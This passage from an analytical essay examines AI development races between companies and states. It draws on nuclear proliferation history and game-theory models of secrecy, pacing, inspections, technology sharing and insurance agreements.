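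Iran's experience doesn't prove that being close to a bomb always invites attack. The article cites a finding by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach that countries with some ability to build nuclear weapons were less likely to become targets in disputes. Iran met all three of Fuhrmann's conditions for this kind of deterrence to succeed: it could make bomb material, it had a great deal at stake, and its programme was not clearly meant for weapons.

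### Four cases from the race models

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate their race model, in which rivals who know the size of the gap between them are more careful when it is large and less careful when it is small. They classify the cases by how large the gap was and whether it was public.

| Case | Information about the gap | Size of the gap | Risk taken by the trailing side |
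|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Private | Large | High |
| Sputnik | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's bomb | Private | Small | Low |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that the United States took risks because it believed it was behind, and might not have done so if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. But Soviet leaders could not have backed them up, because the Soviet Union was not ahead.

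The paper's own figures also suggest that the mistaken belief explains only the beginning of the build-up. The United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, after it had learned that it was ahead. The case is also better evidence that boasting can speed up an arms race than that secrecy makes accidents more likely, since it concerns a bluff and shows the United States building more missiles, not taking less care with them.

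Sputnik fits the model better. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority in the American satellite programme before the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. He then pushed the delayed Vanguard project forward. An American launch failed that December, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. Seeing its rival just ahead appears to have made the United States hurry. But unlike the disasters in the model, which harm everyone, a failed launch harmed only the American programme.

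The missile gap and Sputnik are also not independent cases. Sputnik went into orbit on a version of the first Soviet long-range missile, and Khrushchev made his boast in the same month. The launch proved part of that boast, so the table counts much of the same evidence twice, once as private information and once as public.

South Africa began its secret nuclear weapons programme in 1971, completed its first bomb in 1979 and had made five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals did not know how far South Africa had got. Consistent with this, no rival built its own bomb in response. (They call South Africa's first bomb thermonuclear, but it was a simpler fission bomb.)

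However, South Africa got its bomb 34 years after the United States, so it is odd to call the gap small. South Africa was also not trying to beat anyone, and its programme was only partly secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union and the United States pressed South Africa not to use it. The case shows that a small, partly hidden programme can avoid attack, but it reveals little about close rivals racing towards the same goal.

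Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that most countries accept these terms because they know they are too far behind to win a race. That may be one reason, but a country doesn't need to overtake the United States to benefit from a bomb, as North Korea shows. The treaty also offers access to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries that break it risk retaliation. These incentives could explain why most countries accept the treaty, even if how far behind they are made no difference.

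Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Argentina and Brazil as countries that chose not to race, but the case may even count against the model. The two were near-equal rivals, so under the model, openness should have made them more reckless. But in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and neither built a bomb.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Wars over nuclear programmes are rare, and the famous cases are a biased sample because secrets enter the historical record mainly when someone discovers or confesses them. South Africa revealed its bombs in 1993, after it had dismantled them. If it had kept quiet, the case would probably be missing from studies like these, so the record may understate how often secrecy works.

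Most of the attackers were also ahead of their targets. Israel already had the bomb when it struck Osirak, as did the United States when it invaded Iraq. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. These cases are much weaker evidence about whether a trailing state would attack the leader. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States between 1945 and 1949, although it knew a great deal about the American bomb.

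Nuclear programmes are easier to measure than AI programmes. Inspectors can weigh uranium, satellites can photograph test sites, and other countries can detect explosions. Analysts still made errors of several years. With a lag of about six months between AI developers, an error of a few months would matter as much as the CIA's error of almost four years did in 1949.

### Secrecy that calms and secrecy that provokes

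Secrecy seems to have calmed rivals mainly when they did not know about a programme or felt sure that it was far from success. American analysts knew about the Soviet bomb programme but expected it to succeed years later than it did. Their suspicion stayed low because they were confident in that wrong estimate, not because they were uncertain.

Secrecy was more dangerous when a rival was already suspicious and could not rule out the worst case. American leaders could decide to invade Iraq in 2003 without being certain that it was building a bomb, as long as they thought the danger was large enough. Iraq's history of concealment made that easier to believe.

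Calm that depends on secrecy can also end suddenly. Syria built a reactor in secret, and Israel bombed it in September 2007, within months of obtaining photographs of the inside. Secrecy had protected the reactor until then, but it also meant that Israel discovered the project when it was nearly complete, which left little time to try anything other than an attack.

A leading AI developer would find it hard to achieve the safer kind of secrecy. Its rivals already know that it has a programme, so it would have to convince them that a decisive advance was far away, and keep them convinced despite spies and departing staff. If it merely stopped publishing its progress, they would be unsure how close it was, much as Iraq's enemies were unsure about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

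## Whether anything can replace a binding agreement

Hiding progress from a rival makes most sense if no bargain with that rival would hold. No court can enforce a treaty between great powers, but two sides may still keep to one if each can see what the other is doing and respond in time. A leader that relies on this kind of enforcement can't also hide its progress from its rival.

Whether a promise can replace a binding agreement also depends on what the two sides promise. A promise to share power after gaining a decisive strategic advantage fails because nobody could punish the winner for breaking it. A promise not to pursue that advantage is easier to keep, because each side can still punish the other if it notices cheating early enough.

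### Holding back while the rival does

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that builds AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. A careful country facing a fast one wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either country goes fast, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Against a careful rival, going fast therefore pays if

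(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the better chance of winning is worth 16. If c is 10, each country goes fast whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is 25, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is, but still goes fast if it expects the other to.

Restraint is easier when the countries choose again every year. Suppose c is 10 and each country promises to be careful until the other goes fast, and then to go fast from then on. In each year without AGI, a country earns 3 if both are careful, 2 if both go fast, and 4 if it alone goes fast. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, keeping the promise is worth 87 in total and breaking it is worth 71. If the chance is 70 percent, keeping it is worth 61 and breaking it 63. Breaking the promise becomes the better choice when AGI looks close, because little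 time remains to punish cheating.

### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research steadily raises the level of capability that is safe. While the more capable company stays at or below that level, there is no risk of disaster. Above it, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk may grow the further that company exceeds the safe level. The companies can race at full speed or keep to the safe level, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

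The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with two cutoffs,

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The lower cutoff is the profit growth each company gives up when both pace, and the upper cutoff is the profit growth a company gives up when it paces alone.

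With invented values of 0.5 for g, 0.6 for α and 0.4 for β, all per year, a year at full speed raises a company's own profits by 82 percent and cuts its rival's by a third. The cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.3 per year, which correspond to roughly a 10 percent and a 26 percent chance of disaster in a year of racing.

Below 10 percent, pacing can't last, because the extra profits from racing outweigh the danger. Above 26 percent, constant racing can't last, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 10 and 26 percent, pacing and racing are both stable. The companies would be better off if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone, and each will race if it expects the other to.

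Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies give up less by waiting for it. If g rose to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to about 4 and 11 percent.

Pacing also makes the leader lose its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a company that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. Suppose it needs three months of full-speed work to match the leader's present model, and the leader keeps to a safe level that rises half as fast. The follower catches up after six months and then has to slow down too. This resembles Amodei's view that the United States can slow down by no more than the length of its lead. A leader already far above the safe level won't wait, because it would lose too much growth and remain in danger while safety research caught up.

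### How long a company can hide its best model

So far, each company has been able to see the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays secret for a time L, until its owner releases it and it begins to affect profits and risk. A company that secretly races during this period builds a lead before its rival can respond. If L is six months and safety research moves at half speed, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival then races too, but the company that raced first keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

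If the risk has the same value λ everywhere above the safe level, and companies discount future profits at a rate r, secret racing is worth

1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b)

for each unit of profit a company earns at the start. Here a = r − α + βg + λ covers the time before the rival finds out, and b = r − α + β + λ covers the time after. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). With r at 0.3 and the other numbers as before, pacing is worth 5, and it lasts only if secret racing is worth no more than that.

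| Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Longest secret period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 9% | None |
| 10.4% | 3 months |
| 11.3% | 6 months |
| 14% | 15 months |
| 18% | Nearly 3 years |
| 26% or more | Any length |

This is evidence against keeping rivals ignorant, at least for moderate risks. A company that waits six months instead of three to release its models may make a pacing arrangement impossible, even if it doesn't intend to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside specialists such as the research organisation METR who would track a company's internal models before their release.

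In the model, a secret lead brings higher profits. The model leaves out the hardest case, in which a lead also gives one side the power to disarm the other. Even a short secret period might then make cheating worthwhile. Both companies in the model also know the safe level and the size of the risk, but nobody can measure either for real AI systems.

### When faster news makes things worse

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), examines two companies that can stop but never restart. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, and it ends once both have stopped. If each can see the other stop, neither goes beyond the point at which a company would stop even if its rival stood still. A company is willing to stop there because its rival will see this and stop too.

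Now suppose news of a stop arrives late. Until it does, the company that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates. In a simple version with a constant risk λ greater than α, racing until disaster can be stable if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα).

With r at 0.1, λ at 1, α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, this comes to 15. If the rates are yearly, news would have to take an average of 15 years to arrive for endless racing to be stable. The limit is so long because racing in this example carries a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year. Even with news that slow, the companies might agree to stop.

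But that calculation assumes each company is sure its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that the other will never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers but only about an 8 percent chance that the rival is rational, faster news first harms cooperation and then helps it.

| Average delay before news of a stop | What rational companies can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2 years and 4 months | Stop together on an agreed date, though they may also race |
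| Between about 7 months and 2 years and 4 months | Only race |
| Less than about 7 months | Stop first and expect a rational rival to follow |

When news travels very slowly, a company that waits for proof that its rival has stopped will spend years in a dangerous race, so it may as well stop on the agreed date. When news travels faster, waiting is less dangerous, so both companies wait and neither stops. When news travels faster still, a company can stop first without being exposed for long.

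So a small improvement in monitoring could break an agreement that a large improvement would support. This is a valid argument for knowing less about rivals, but it applies only under narrow conditions. In this example, intermediate levels of monitoring stop being harmful if each company thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that the other is rational.

### Inspections that reveal too much

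Rivals can shorten these delays by letting inspectors in, but inspectors may learn more than their hosts can safely reveal. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Inspections have to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side has reason to use what it learns to attack.

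Suppose a deal is worth 50 to each side. If the inspected side cheats, it gets 70 if nobody notices and 35 if inspectors catch it, so it will keep the deal only if the chance of being caught is at least 57 percent. The inspecting side would get 40 by attacking without inside knowledge. If perfect inspections would raise that to 50, inspections can be as thorough as the two sides like, because an attack would never be worth more than the deal. But if perfect inspections would raise it to 70, and weaker ones would raise it in proportion, any inspection that catches more than a third of cheating makes an attack worth more than the deal. In that case, no level of inspection can deter cheating without also giving the inspecting side a reason to attack.

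Iraq faced this problem after 1991. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States needed those inspections because Iraq had hidden much of its biological weapons programme for years after the war. Outsiders discovered it only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 2002, American analysts weren't surprised by the lack of direct evidence, because they knew Iraq was good at concealment.

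Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required, because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses. But the great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude, more hopefully, that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed all cheating immediately and nothing else. This would hold even for a weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could counter only slowly, because cheating would leave the second side no worse off than if it had never signed. The obstacle to a deal is therefore that the inspecting side can't promise not to misuse what it sees; a large, fast shift in power alone would not prevent one.

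Inspections are never perfect, though. If one side cheated during a mutual AI pause, the honest side would lose development time until it found out. The less time it takes to turn a lead into lasting superiority, the sooner the honest side would need to detect the cheating.

Following the example of the naval agreements, two governments could start by limiting what outsiders can already see. They could cap the number or size of their largest data centres and check each other's compliance mostly by satellite. This would slow the growth of computing power, but it would also restrict a great deal of ordinary business, and the checks wouldn't show whether one side had found a better algorithm.

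### Why AI is a hard case

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look almost identical, so inspectors would need deep access to tell them apart. The same systems are also used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, so such access would expose much more than the forbidden work.

They reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency for this reason. An inspector in a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's army or its other industries, but an inspector checking a general-purpose AI model might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it.

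One proposed alternative is to make military AI easier to recognise. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets still stood above ground. Governments made these choices for military and engineering reasons, but the choices also made the missiles easier to tell apart from the space rockets.

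For AI, a "cartel" of leading states and companies would set the rules. It might require military systems to carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware or produce explanations of their decisions that people can check. Members would share military AI only with countries that followed the rules. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons, as American chemical firms did when they supported the ban on chemical weapons. Those firms stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets.

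A mark identifies only systems whose owners have added it, so a government that wanted to hide a military model could leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe suggest audits to check compliance, but these could bring back the problem of inspectors seeing too much.

The cartel also depends on the lead being modest. In a footnote, Vaynman and Volpe say that nobody must be able to keep a secret advantage for long or gain very much from it, and that being first to AGI must not allow a state to eliminate its adversaries. The cartel fails without those conditions, but if they hold, the trailing side has much less reason to attack even without a cartel. The cartel also regulates how armies use AI rather than how fast developers advance, so a worried government would learn little from it about the lag.

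Abraham and colleagues likewise conclude that shared fear of AGI won't be enough without a way to verify restraint. In their game, even a country that would rather be careful goes fast if it believes its rival is going fast.

### Sharing the technology

A leader could also reduce the trailing side's fear by giving it some of the technology. In the earlier model of preventive war, the trailing side attacked because its chance of winning was about to collapse. Sharing enough to prevent that collapse would remove its reason to attack.

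How much the recipient has to trust the leader depends on the form of the gift. If the leader hands over a copy of a model, the recipient doesn't have to trust the leader, who can't take the copy back. If the leader provides access through a service instead, it can switch that access off. A share of future profits is weaker still, since it is only a promise.

Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but also better able to attack, as Mueller notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Sharing can also make an accident more likely by turning a comfortable lead into a close race, in which the leader may cut back on safety to stay ahead.

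The leader might therefore share knowledge only if the follower agreed to leave the race. Stafford and Trager found that the size of the gap partly determines whether sharing can prevent a race. One reason is that the leader can offer less to a follower that is further behind. If winning is worth 100, a follower with a 10 percent chance of winning gives up an expected 10 by leaving, while one with a 45 percent chance gives up 45.

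Such an exchange still needs verification, because the follower could take the technology and continue its own development in secret. Delivering the technology in stages may help. Mueller observes that rewards work best when the benefits continue but depend on good behaviour. He also suggests that an international AI project might reassure China even if it left China out, as long as Beijing thought America's allies would restrain Washington.

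### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

Secrecy leaves one side knowing more than the other. Rivals can also be equally uncertain about the future, which may help them reach a deal. Two equally matched developers don't know which of them will win, so each has a reason to insure itself against losing.

Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, and each side values an outcome at its square root, so that the first few units matter more than the last. Without a deal, each side has an even chance of winning, so the average value to it is 5, the same as receiving 25 for certain. If they agree that the winner will give the loser 30, the average rises to 6.9, the same as receiving 48 for certain. Both gain from the deal because neither knows yet which of them will win.

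The opportunity for an agreement shrinks as a leader emerges. With the same numbers, a side will sign only if it thinks its chance of winning is below 77 percent. At 90 percent, it would give up at most about 5 for an agreement, and it would give up nothing once it has won.

Insurance also makes rivals less eager to race. In the first example from Abraham and colleagues, going fast raised a country's expected winnings by 16, more than the cost of 10. If the winner had to give the loser 20, the gap between winning and losing would shrink from 80 to 40, and going fast would raise expected winnings by only 8, less than the cost. Each country would then prefer to be careful as long as the other was.

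The agreement doesn't require either side to keep secrets, and secrets would undermine it. A developer that privately knew it was about to win would refuse to sign, or sign without meaning to pay. Its rival might also interpret an eager offer as weakness.

Insurance still requires something that binds the winner to pay. If each side thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the other would pay, a promised payment of 30 is worth about 3, and the insurance has almost no effect. The two sides could reduce this problem by exchanging part of the payment in advance. Shares in each other's AI companies would be easy to exchange, but a government with a decisive advantage could cancel them. Copies of models, or chips located on the other side's territory, would be harder to take back.

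Such a deal looks more feasible between American companies, where the lead changes within weeks, than between the United States and China, which is about six months behind. Companies are also subject to courts, at least until one company becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts.

### What governments and companies have agreed

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If both men meant what they said, their companies are closer to a situation where each would hold back if the other did than to one where each would race regardless.

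Support for slowing down grew during the year. In July, more than 1,300 people signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to pace AI development. Amodei called for pacing in September, and Fudenberg and Koh list Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who then supported him. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

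A company that planned to race could easily make these statements too. Embedded evaluators would provide stronger evidence because they would shorten the time in which a company could cheat undetected. They would need access to unreleased models and permission to tell rivals what they found, at least in outline. A company may accept evaluators from its own country much more readily than a government would accept evaluators working for its rival.

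The United States and China have agreed to less. The dialogue they launched in November is meant to have them warn each other about AI incidents and, Bessent expected, exchange testing methods. Neither step limits what either country may build or lets it see the other's unreleased models.

Exchanging testing methods may still help. Pacing requires both sides to agree on roughly what level of capability is safe, and they can't do that while they measure capability in different ways. A common test would let them set a shared limit, though each would still have to trust the other's report of which models it had tested.
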